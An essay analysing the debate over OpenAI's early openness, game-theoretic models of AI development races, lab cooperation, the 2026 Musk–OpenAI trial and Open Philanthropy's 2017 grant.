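Openness clearly helps only in the top-left cell of the table, and Alexander questioned whether it helped much even there. He argued that Microsoft Windows had seemed an unbreakable monopoly until Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments can break up a company that grows too powerful. For an AI to defeat a government before the government could react would require a hard takeoff, the case where openness is most dangerous. He admitted that a world run by Google's Larry Page would be worse than constitutional government, but he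 refused to weigh that against human extinction.

He says little about the case where progress is gradual but control is difficult. This is the largest gap in his argument, because many people who took AI risk seriously expected something like it. In that case, developers can learn from failures while systems are weak, and outsiders can find faults in published designs. But competitors can also deploy flawed systems year after year. We can't tell from the Dr. Amoral argument which effect is bigger.

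Dr. Amoral also needs a supercomputer. If advanced AI requires a vast amount of hardware, publishing the plans helps a few rich organisations but not most careless people. Alexander also attacked a more open OpenAI than its founders had announced. He quoted the launch statement without the word "safely", which was still on the website the day after the launch, when MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it. But he was right that Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

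Near the end, Alexander considered a more sympathetic explanation. Musk, Altman and their colleagues had read Bostrom and knew these arguments. Alexander had talked to people in the field and got the impression that several careless teams were already moving faster than anyone had expected. If so, OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation" in which Dr. Good had fallen behind and was gambling that help from academics and open-source programmers would let her catch up and do at least some safety research. He hoped that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

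This admission weakens his case more than he acknowledged. If Dr. Amoral is going to win anyway, Dr. Good has little lead to give away, and a risky plan may be better than none. The founders started from a similar view, that nobody could stop AI and somebody other than Google should build it.

### Openness now and openness later

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom defined openness as promptly releasing all relevant source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He concluded that openness was probably good in the short run and probably bad near the end of a race to superintelligence.

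The short-run case for openness is ordinary economics. Many people can use the same algorithm without using it up, so giving it away spreads the benefits at little cost. One more open lab would have a small effect, since Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their work. Over a somewhat longer period, one lab's openness would probably speed up AI research a little, and Bostrom expected faster progress at that stage to do more good than harm.

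For the long run, he separated the control problem, his name for alignment, from the political problem of getting the people who control AI to use it for the common good. Openness might make AI arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare, but he thought this effect was weak. He gave much more weight to how openness would affect the leading developer's advantage. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest.

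A lead matters most if some of the controls can only be built once the rest of the AI is finished. If they take six months to build and ten rivals are a month behind, a developer that stops to build them only hands the lead to someone less careful. A large lead is also necessary if the controls make the AI run a hundred times slower, because a developer with a small lead would fall behind by using them. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

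The risk from publication should be considered separately from the risk of a second lab, because publication can create many more competitors. If each developer near the front has a hypothetical, independent 10% chance of going ahead recklessly, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one developer, 19% with two and 65% with ten. A single new lab therefore does much less damage than publication that creates nine. If the second lab is unusually careful, with only a 2% chance of recklessness, the total for two labs is about 12%. This is the best case for a safety-minded rival, but it assumes that neither lab becomes more reckless because the other exists, and formal models of AI races give reason to doubt that assumption.

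Bostrom considered the founders' hope for many AIs but doubted it. Many competing humans did nothing to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them, so many competing AIs might do nothing to protect us. Openness could also make the AIs more alike, because developers would copy the same code along with its flaws. Many AIs with the same flaw wouldn't protect us much better than one.

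He did accept that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, though even this depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, openness favours governments and large companies that can buy it. If all that is missing is one last clever idea, openness could let a small group add that idea to everyone else's published work and take over.

Openness had advantages for safety too. Bostrom thought it easier to fool yourself about whether your AI is safe than about whether it works, so safety research may gain most from outside critics. He favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans, which labs could share while keeping their most powerful designs private.

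One compromise is for a lab to publish its research now and stop later. If advanced AI is decades away, rivals would have learned today's results by then anyway, so publishing early gives them little lasting advantage. But Bostrom pointed out that a lab free to stop whenever it likes hasn't promised to share if it wins, and people who fear a monopoly want that promise.

### "Yup"

OpenAI's founders had chosen the compromise before most of this debate. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. This is roughly the process Alexander hoped for. The emails don't make clear whether the final bylaws contained the rule, but Altman was already planning for exceptions when he told Levy that everything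 would be available to everyone.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sent Alexander's essay to Musk and warned him that openness "may increase the risk to the world". The sender's name was blacked out for years, but the version from the 2026 trial, published by Internal Tech Emails (2026), identifies him as Hassabis. He had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but he was also repeating an argument that people with no stake in DeepMind found persuasive.

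Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised Alexander's argument accurately and didn't dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

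Sutskever's reply largely answers the objection to publication. If the danger is a hard takeoff, a lab can stop publishing before it gets near one. But someone must still recognise early enough that one is near, and a hard takeoff is supposedly dangerous because it gives little warning. The reply also abandons much of the public case for OpenAI. If OpenAI shares only the benefits of its science, it is one organisation with a powerful AI and good intentions, which is how DeepMind's founders might have described themselves.

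The recruiting motive appears elsewhere in the emails. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Brockman thought entering the field as a neutral group, ready to work with everyone, was the best way to become a leading lab. Bostrom argued more generally that young researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that wants the best of them has a selfish reason to be open.

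The founders disclosed part of their plan. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired, explaining that giving away research was best in the short term but that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology. Musk approved the answers. By April 2017 a LessWrong commenter who had talked to OpenAI staff had reported that they were less open than the name suggested. The founders were much less frank about their reason for sharing research in the meantime, which was recruitment.

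Musk later gave a different account. In a February 2023 tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had named the lab "Open" AI because it was to be open source, as a counterweight to Google. After he sued, OpenAI published Sutskever's email in March 2024 as proof that Musk had understood the mission did not require giving away AGI. Fortune (2024) read the emails the same way. Musk answered Sutskever's long email with only "Yup", but that reply is better evidence of what he accepted in 2016 than a tweet seven years later.

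The courts have not settled who was right about the founding promises. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject Musk's claims. According to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury was only advisory, but that the judge adopted its verdict.

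The case did produce evidence about the other half of the founders' promise, the nonprofit. In July 2017 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of that year and a for-profit company from 2018. The talks broke down in September over who would control it. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, then reported Altman telling her that the move to a for-profit had "irked" Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky had possibly offered more money, without committing to it, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This account is third-hand, but it is rare evidence of a director objecting in private. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI couldn't credibly claim to be committed to the nonprofit if it became a benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company, a few months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* called this the most damaging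 evidence against OpenAI at the trial. The founders had told the public in 2015 that freedom from financial obligations set them apart, and within two years they were planning to give some of it up.

### DeepMind's lost lead

OpenAI could not answer the complaint that it was a rival by becoming less open. Ben Hoffman, the critic of Open Philanthropy's grant, made that complaint in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), published on LessWrong and his own blog.

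Hoffman concluded that however dangerous DeepMind was on its own, having a rival made it more dangerous. In Hoffman's account, DeepMind starts far ahead of everyone else, so it can stop and check its work if it thinks it is about to do something dangerous. Then OpenAI arrives, and people come to regard it as a close competitor. Each lab has more reason to trust itself than the other. If one fears that the other will release an unsafe superintelligence first, it may skip some safety work to get ahead. The other notices, becomes alarmed and hurries too. This can happen even if neither lab is reckless or greedy.

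He added that OpenAI's publications would help other competitors, some of whom might care less about safety than either lab. He knew OpenAI employed careful people, including his former housemate Paul Christiano, but he couldn't see why alignment research and an effort to advance the state of the art belonged in the same organisation.

Hoffman's worry about a race applied only if the two labs' research led towards superintelligence, and he thought it probably didn't. If it didn't, he was happy for OpenAI to publish, but complained that it drew money and attention away from groups working directly on alignment. It was still reasonable for him to warn about the less likely case, because the danger was human extinction.

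His weakest premise is that DeepMind had a comfortable lead, for which he gave no evidence beyond the lab's reputation. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 of the graphics processors used to train AI, and that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. The figures for the other labs are a competitor's guesses, but if they are roughly right, DeepMind already had well-equipped rivals in Google Brain and Facebook's lab. OpenAI could shorten DeepMind's lead but could hardly have been the only threat to it.

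### What the commenters said

Hoffman wrote that he had found nobody willing to defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. Several people under his post came close.

One commenter argued that Hoffman had mistaken the purpose of OpenAI, which was to stop Google, or any other single organisation or government, from gaining an unbeatable first-mover advantage and using it to dominate everyone else, not to solve alignment. The commenter thought a nonprofit was better than "continuing to merely trust Google to not be evil", but still considered OpenAI a poor solution because, like Google, it was in California and under American law. This defence is coherent for anyone who fears powerful people more than uncontrolled machines, but it doesn't answer Hoffman, who thought that nobody, Google included, would control a superintelligence built in a hurry.

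Another commenter asked whether the real race would be between secret projects funded by the American and Chinese governments. If so, closing OpenAI would change very little. The commenter suggested watching for governments hiring the best AI researchers away from companies as a sign of this. Someone replied that a government could just pay Google or Baidu to do the work. Someone else defended Hoffman, arguing that two cautious powers can negotiate or hold off, and that each extra competitor makes this harder. The founders also worried about China. When Musk read in July 2017 that Beijing aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, he told Brockman and Sutskever that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed and sketched a path that ended in a government project at some unknown date.

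A commenter from a machine-learning start-up said that colleagues there took superintelligence seriously over lunch but couldn't see how their own work would lead to it. Their models struggled with reading comprehension and with following a conversation, and needed constant engineering. They expected developers to become more careful as superintelligence approached. Hoffman partly agreed about the research. But a race undermines the expectation that developers will be careful later, since they may have the least time to spare when the danger is greatest.

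One reply was that openness can prevent races. A developer who suspects a rival of secretly approaching a breakthrough will start a secret project too, or try to sabotage or steal the rival's work. Developers have less to fear if they can see each other's progress. Bostrom had made the related point that people who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Both mechanisms require trust that the openness will last, and by 2016 OpenAI's founders had privately agreed that OpenAI's openness would not last.

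### A counterweight has to keep up

The aims of preventing a monopoly and avoiding a race conflict more directly than either side admitted. OpenAI could do more to stop Google from monopolising AI only by becoming a more serious competitor, which would also leave Google less time to test its systems.

In their emails, the founders sounded as if they were racing DeepMind from the first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and he asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That afternoon, Musk told the new staff that they were hopelessly outgunned but had right on their side. In February 2016, he wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency" and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said that if DeepMind won, its philosophy of one mind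 ruling the world would be very bad news.

Musk offered no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy. By September 2017, his co-founders were worried about how much power he himself might hold, even if his intentions were good. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", that they shared Musk's fear of Hassabis creating one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to give Musk the power to create one.

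Keeping up also changed OpenAI's goals. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what the lab needed in order to build safe AGI: the best AI results every year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 processors, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The last requirement contradicted the idea of many equal AIs. A week later he reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms for its latest results, so openness was helping the company that OpenAI existed to counterbalance. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had left for Tesla, concluded that a lab that can't seriously compete with Google but publishes everything may be "making things worse", because Google can copy each advance and apply it on a larger scale.

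The same day, Musk said OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI compared well with DeepMind, since each had produced one of the two major demonstrations of the past five years. Musk wanted to expand at OpenAI or Tesla, and Brockman wanted more money and staff for OpenAI, so neither is a neutral judge of how close the race was. But if Musk was right that OpenAI was hopelessly behind, that weakens both sides of the public debate, because OpenAI had neither taken away DeepMind's lead nor become a counterweight to it.

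Brockman's email contains the best answer to Hoffman in the private record. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, and he argued that OpenAI should make it known that it wouldn't destroy the world in a race to the finish. A rival that is willing to stand aside can compete with a monopolist for years without causing a final race. But the other lab has to believe the promise, and Brockman made it in the same email as plans for custom hardware, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

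The emails contain almost no evidence about Hoffman's prediction, which was about DeepMind. They describe DeepMind bidding for researchers, from the point of view of the people it was bidding against. They give no example of DeepMind testing less, or releasing something sooner, because OpenAI existed.

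## How does competition between labs affect the care each one takes?

Hoffman expected a rival to make DeepMind less careful, but he could not estimate by how much. *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, had already put the same worry into a small mathematical model. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it in October 2013, three months before Google bought DeepMind. In the model, the leading team's care depends on how far ahead it is and on how much the runner-up would mind losing. Critics of OpenAI worried mostly about the size of the lead, while people who wanted influence over the labs could hope to change how much the runner-up would mind losing.

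### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The team's enmity, *e*, is how much it loses when a rival wins safely. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Musk's fear that Hassabis would create a dictatorship suggests an enmity close to 1. Brockman's view that OpenAI shouldn't destroy the world to finish first suggests a lower one.

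Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability its lead, *d*.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*.
2. The runner-up's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is its payoff from overtaking.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up gets 1 − *e* when it does. Its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
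4. The runner-up therefore stays behind if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*. This simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the runner-up to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give this level as *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1.

| Lead | Runner-up's enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
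| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the first row, if both teams start with full safety, the runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which it much prefers to losing to a team it hates. The leader responds by cutting its own safety a little, and the runner-up cuts again. They stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.3, because the runner-up could then overtake only by dropping all precautions and making disaster certain. The chance of disaster is then 70%, even though both teams act rationally and want to avoid one.

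### Enmity and the lead

The case for influence rests on the change from the first row to the second. If someone the runner-up trusts persuades it that a rival's success would be tolerable, the leader can take more care and the risk falls from 70% to 40%. The case against a second lab rests on the change from the first row to the third. The new runner-up is half as hostile, but it is so close behind that the risk rises to 80%. With a rival whose enmity is 0.5, the risk stays at or below 70% only if the lead is at least 0.15.

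That comparison favors the new lab because it assumes the old runner-up disappears. Normally the runner-up would remain, and the leader would have to be safe from both rivals, so its safety would be the lower of the two ratios. Suppose the old rival is 0.3 behind with enmity 1, and a friendly new one is 0.2 behind with enmity 0.5. The ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, so the leader's safety stays at 0.3. In this model, a new lab that remains behind can't make the leader safer merely by being friendly. A new lab can reduce the risk only by taking the lead with a better margin or by making the other teams less hostile.

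This supports Hoffman's objection to founding OpenAI, if DeepMind did have a lead to lose, but it doesn't settle whether Open Philanthropy should have joined OpenAI's board fifteen months later. By then OpenAI existed, and its attitude to losing was one of the few things an outsider might change. In the model, the leader's safety depends on the runner-up's enmity but not on the leader's own. If DeepMind was ahead, Karnofsky could have reduced the risk by making OpenAI more willing to see DeepMind win. Urging DeepMind to be careful would have achieved nothing in the model, since the leader already takes as much care as it can without losing.

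Real labs don't know the chance of disaster. A lab that thinks its system is 90% safe when it is 50% safe could become more careful just by learning the truth, and a good adviser might help with that. The model leaves out this kind of influence because every team in it understands the danger perfectly. Its quantities, such as a lab's lead, also have no real units and haven't been measured, so the table can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk but can't estimate the risk from OpenAI or DeepMind.

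### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues didn't fix the lead. They gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and averaged the risk over all the possible draws. A higher maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these results when enmity is 1:

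| Maximum capability | Teams | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk. When nobody knows who is ahead, each of five teams has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team's own lack of precautions harms it only if it wins, so one of five teams expects less harm from being reckless than one of two would, while a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning by just as much. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners in that situation and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

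Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance of how close the race is was safest, because teams that discover they are in a close race cut their precautions. This counts against the argument that openness prevents races. But they also warned that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to make agreements, and they recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams to reduce enmity.

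Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised the result on information using a similar model of rival states. They found that revealing capabilities can make rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, or harder if they learn they are close. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a much better chance of winning. The 2013 model is an extreme case, because even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

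### What the model leaves out

The 2013 race model has one winner and one prize. That fits a hard takeoff, in which the first lab to finish may decide everything, but it fits gradual progress badly, because a lab that comes second with one product can come first with the next. *To regulate or not* (2019) modeled a race over many rounds of development, in which unsafe teams move faster but face a risk themselves. It found that the distance to the finish affects when teams benefit from skipping safety precautions.

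The teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, so they can't adjust it during the race if they have a frightening accident, discover a more efficient safety method or see a rival slow down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a dynamic version was possible. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) pointed out another of their assumptions, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. If an accident mainly ruined the company that caused it, each company would fear its rivals' accidents less but have more reason to prevent its own.

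The model has no regulator either. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion from 2017, a reader suggested that Armstrong add one. Suppose there are two teams and the law requires each to have safety of at least 0.6. The runner-up can't go below that, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 can choose 0.9 and still win. The risk drops from 70% to 10%, even though enmity is still 1. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader can choose 0.7 and the risk is 30%. An enforceable minimum therefore reduces the risk more than halving enmity did. But the regulator must be able to measure safety and must have authority over every serious competitor, which would have been difficult with DeepMind in London, OpenAI in California and China announcing its own plans.

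### When rivals cooperate

Companies in many industries want to release products quickly but don't race each other to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) used the example of drug companies and attributed this mainly to regulation, liability and customers, which make unsafe products expensive to sell. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers can't judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on other people, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

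The three authors worked at OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in showing that rival labs could coexist safely. Their argument is still useful because it lists five conditions that make responsible development more likely. Two labs each decide whether to develop responsibly (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). The values in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better for the lab that is deciding.

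| Condition | What it means | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The other lab will probably be careful | *p* |
| Shared upside | Both labs do well if both are careful | 10 |
| Low exposure | A lab loses little if it alone is careful | 0 |
| Low advantage | A lab gains little if it alone cuts corners | 8 |
| Shared downside | Both labs do badly if both cut corners | 4 |

If *p* is the probability that the other lab is careful, a careful lab can expect 10*p* and a careless one 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Being careful is therefore the better choice if *p* is more than two-thirds. If liability law takes 2 from any lab that cuts corners, the careless payoffs fall from 8 and 4 to 6 and 2, and *p* only has to be more than one-third. But if being the only careless lab is worth 12 instead of 8, a lab does better by cutting corners even when it is certain that its rival won't.

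Askell and colleagues agreed with the 2013 model that close competitors make the problem worse, because cutting corners is then more likely to win the race. They were more hopeful about labs that compete repeatedly. AI development might be a continual effort to stay ahead, in which case a lab that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. They conceded that very rapid progress could make it a single contest again, and that in a long race one company's lead may grow until it is permanent.

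"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, doing safety research together, opening labs to suitable oversight and rewarding high standards. Open Philanthropy's contacts at OpenAI could plausibly have helped with the first two, although OpenAI and DeepMind researchers were already doing some safety research together. If rivals believed OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI, that promise would help even more, because it would reduce OpenAI's enmity towards such a project almost to zero.

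But friendly relations are weaker than enforcement. Askell and colleagues compared self-regulation in the American nuclear industry and the chemical industry. The nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. AI labs had no such regulator. Several have since adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that these work in the long term. It also noted that a company that delays a release for testing still risks losing customers to a less careful one.

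### Talking about a race

A lab chooses its level of safety based on the lead it thinks it has. Suppose the leader's real lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, but both labs believe the lead is only 0.1. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk is 90% when it could have been 70%. Portraying a rival as a villain also increases the risk, by raising enmity.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of an AI race as a danger in itself. They considered its risks alongside those of an actual race, including labs cutting corners on safety and countries coming into conflict. They asked researchers to respond and looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. They accepted that the talk reflected something real, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers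 and China had announced its ambition to lead the world. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that governments should worry less about falling behind than about the belief in a race pushing everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Askell and colleagues also warned that hostile rhetoric could become self-fulfilling.

In Hoffman's account, labs start to hurry once people regard them as close competitors. OpenAI's founders were an obvious target for this criticism because they talked as if they were racing DeepMind, but it also applies to OpenAI's opponents. Hoffman's own essay announced that OpenAI had taken away DeepMind's lead, which encourages people to see the two labs as close competitors, though he could hardly have warned about a race without mentioning one. The sensible lesson is to be accurate about how close the labs are, which outsiders in 2017 couldn't easily be. It is believable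 that labs hurry when they are seen as close competitors, but there is little evidence for it.

### Races in which labs can slow down

Later models let competitors react to each other, which changes several of the 2013 conclusions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a narrower lead isn't always worse. When two states are very hostile and one is slightly behind, the weaker state may gamble on a risky technology to get ahead. If it catches up, it has less reason to gamble and the shared risk falls. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and pairs who had both been unsafe tended to stay that way. Participants in a simplified game are a poor substitute for lab managers, but the finding suggests that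 a lab desperate to catch up may be as dangerous as a leader worried about losing its lead.

Economists still disagree about whether fear of disaster restrains a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even an enormous catastrophe won't deter competitors if all of them suffer it, because a lab that expects its rival to go ahead anyway gains little safety by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reached a more hopeful result by assuming that each firm can see when the other stops. Once the danger is high enough, a firm that stops can expect its rival to stop too, which limits how far they will go. But if news of a stop travels slowly, or neither firm trusts the other to be rational, they may race until disaster is certain. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm a rival's stop may prefer to wait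 for the rival to stop first.

The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Of the two patterns the economists study, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low. Both are stable at middling risk, so expectations matter a great deal, and only restraint is stable at high risk. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

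Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they note that firms which also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier. This is a better argument for putting concerned people into labs than anything in the 2013 model. But secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can build more powerful systems internally for some time before its rival finds out can gain a larger lead by cheating. A director such as Karnofsky could see what his own lab was doing, but his duty of confidentiality would normally have prevented him from reassuring its rivals.

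## What did OpenAI gain from a grant it did not seem to need?

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, and some people thought Karnofsky's board seat was a bargain at that price. Hoffman disagreed in April 2017. He argued that the low price meant Open Philanthropy was giving up a lot in some other way, because OpenAI hardly needed the money and must have received something else for the seat. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's public support, which would persuade people who worried about AI that OpenAI deserved their help.

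A commenter on his blog replied that OpenAI might not have much of the $1 billion yet. Hoffman's answer turned his argument into a dilemma:

- If $30 million mattered to OpenAI, the grant enlarged a lab whose work, in his view, increased the danger from AI.
- If it didn't matter, OpenAI had sold the seat for an endorsement, and Open Philanthropy had paid with its reputation.

The grant either made a material difference to OpenAI or it didn't, but the conclusions Hoffman drew from each case need more support. If the money mattered, it could have bought enough influence to outweigh the harm. If it didn't, the low price doesn't prove that there was a hidden payment.

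### How much money did OpenAI have?

OpenAI had received far less than $1 billion. By OpenAI's count, Musk donated $38 million before he left the board in February 2018, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had a motive to play down his contribution, since he was suing it, but Musk used the same figure in court, according to *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, a newsletter article on the trial. The article attributes the whole $1 billion pledge to Musk, while OpenAI's launch announcement attributed it to its backers as a group, which is probably right.

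Musk gave OpenAI $38 million over the 26 months from its launch to his departure, or about $17.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was more than half of that. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its costs, according to a frequently repeated figure. If so, its total spending that year was around $32 million, and $10 million would cover nearly a third of it. Brockman counted about 40 people at OpenAI at the start of 2017, so $10 million a year came to about $250,000 per person.

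The commenter was therefore right to distinguish pledges from money in the bank. But the grant was tiny compared with OpenAI's ambitions. OpenAI (2024) says its research progress in early 2017 led it to realise that the computing power for AGI would cost billions of dollars. A lab in that position has good use for $10 million a year in cash. It also benefits from a respected supporter, because it will soon need to raise a hundred times as much. Hoffman's choice between the money and the name makes it easy to miss that OpenAI could have gained from both.

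### Would OpenAI have grown more slowly without the grant?

The commenter who recalled Karnofsky pressing OpenAI's leaders to think about safety was Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant. Moskovitz wrote that he had looked back at messages from around 2016 and talked to Karnofsky before answering. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI had needed the grant to start up, which must be right, since OpenAI was already fifteen months old when it received the grant.

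Moskovitz thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. In that case, the grant gave OpenAI more time as a nonprofit. He hoped that this had slowed AI progress, and he doubted that the grant had sped it up. Without the grant, OpenAI's original backers, including Musk, might instead have given more. If they would have replaced the whole $30 million, the grant saved them money and left OpenAI's budget unchanged.

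The for-profit explanation fits Shivon Zilis's message that the planned change had irked Karnofsky and that he had possibly offered more money to prevent it. But it can't have been much of a reason for the original grant, because by OpenAI's own timeline the founders agreed on a for-profit in the summer of 2017, a few months after Open Philanthropy made the grant. Moskovitz is also defending a grant made with his own money, and nobody else has published the messages he consulted.

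One critic answered him by comparing research to drawing from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. With *n* draws, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If OpenAI had only $38 million from other sources, a further $30 million would raise its chance from 32% to 50%. If it had $1 billion, success would already be almost certain and the grant would add practically nothing. How much the grant could have accelerated OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how much of the pledged money was actually paid.

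Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, which he described as a pure research lab for most of its life, and had watched it raise several rounds. It needed only an investor who liked the story and some smaller milestones. OpenAI had better-known researchers than most start-ups, and it could have asked its original funders for more of what they had pledged. His experience is a good reason to think OpenAI would have survived without Open Philanthropy. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI would have done the same research at the same speed, because a lab that has to find $10 million a year elsewhere may hire later or run fewer experiments.

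### Does a low price imply a hidden payment?

Hoffman's inference from the price can be written as a simple condition. Let *C* be what the seat cost OpenAI in lost control, *M* the money it received, and *E* the value of everything else it received, including endorsement. OpenAI would agree to the deal if

*M* + *E* ≥ *C*.

If the seat cost OpenAI the equivalent of $100 million, a $30 million grant was worth accepting only if OpenAI also gained at least $70 million in other benefits. If the seat cost only $5 million, the grant alone would explain why OpenAI accepted. Hoffman assumed that this cost, *C*, was large but gave no evidence.

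Moskovitz thought *C* was small. He wrote that new companies normally give board seats to their main investors, and that OpenAI wanted good relations with its funders and directors. He remembered Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with "no worries if not". Karnofsky would also have been an easy director to accept, since Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders.

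This is a good answer to Hoffman, but it is awkward for Open Philanthropy. A director who takes almost no control from the founders probably can't stop them from doing what they want. He can still be useful if he persuades them, because good advice benefits both the person who gives it and the person who takes it. The comparison with start-ups also helps Hoffman a little, because founders often accept less money from a famous investor whose name attracts other people. The normal practice Moskovitz described can therefore include trading money for reputation.

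In the comments on Hoffman's own blog, Aceso Under Glass, a blogger who disclosed a friendship with someone closely linked to both organisations, suggested several other explanations for the low price. OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free, but charged a fee to make it easier to refuse other groups that wanted one. The grant might have paid for a secret project that OpenAI was neglecting, or Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found nobody else who could use it. The blogger later said that these were invented possibilities, not inside information.

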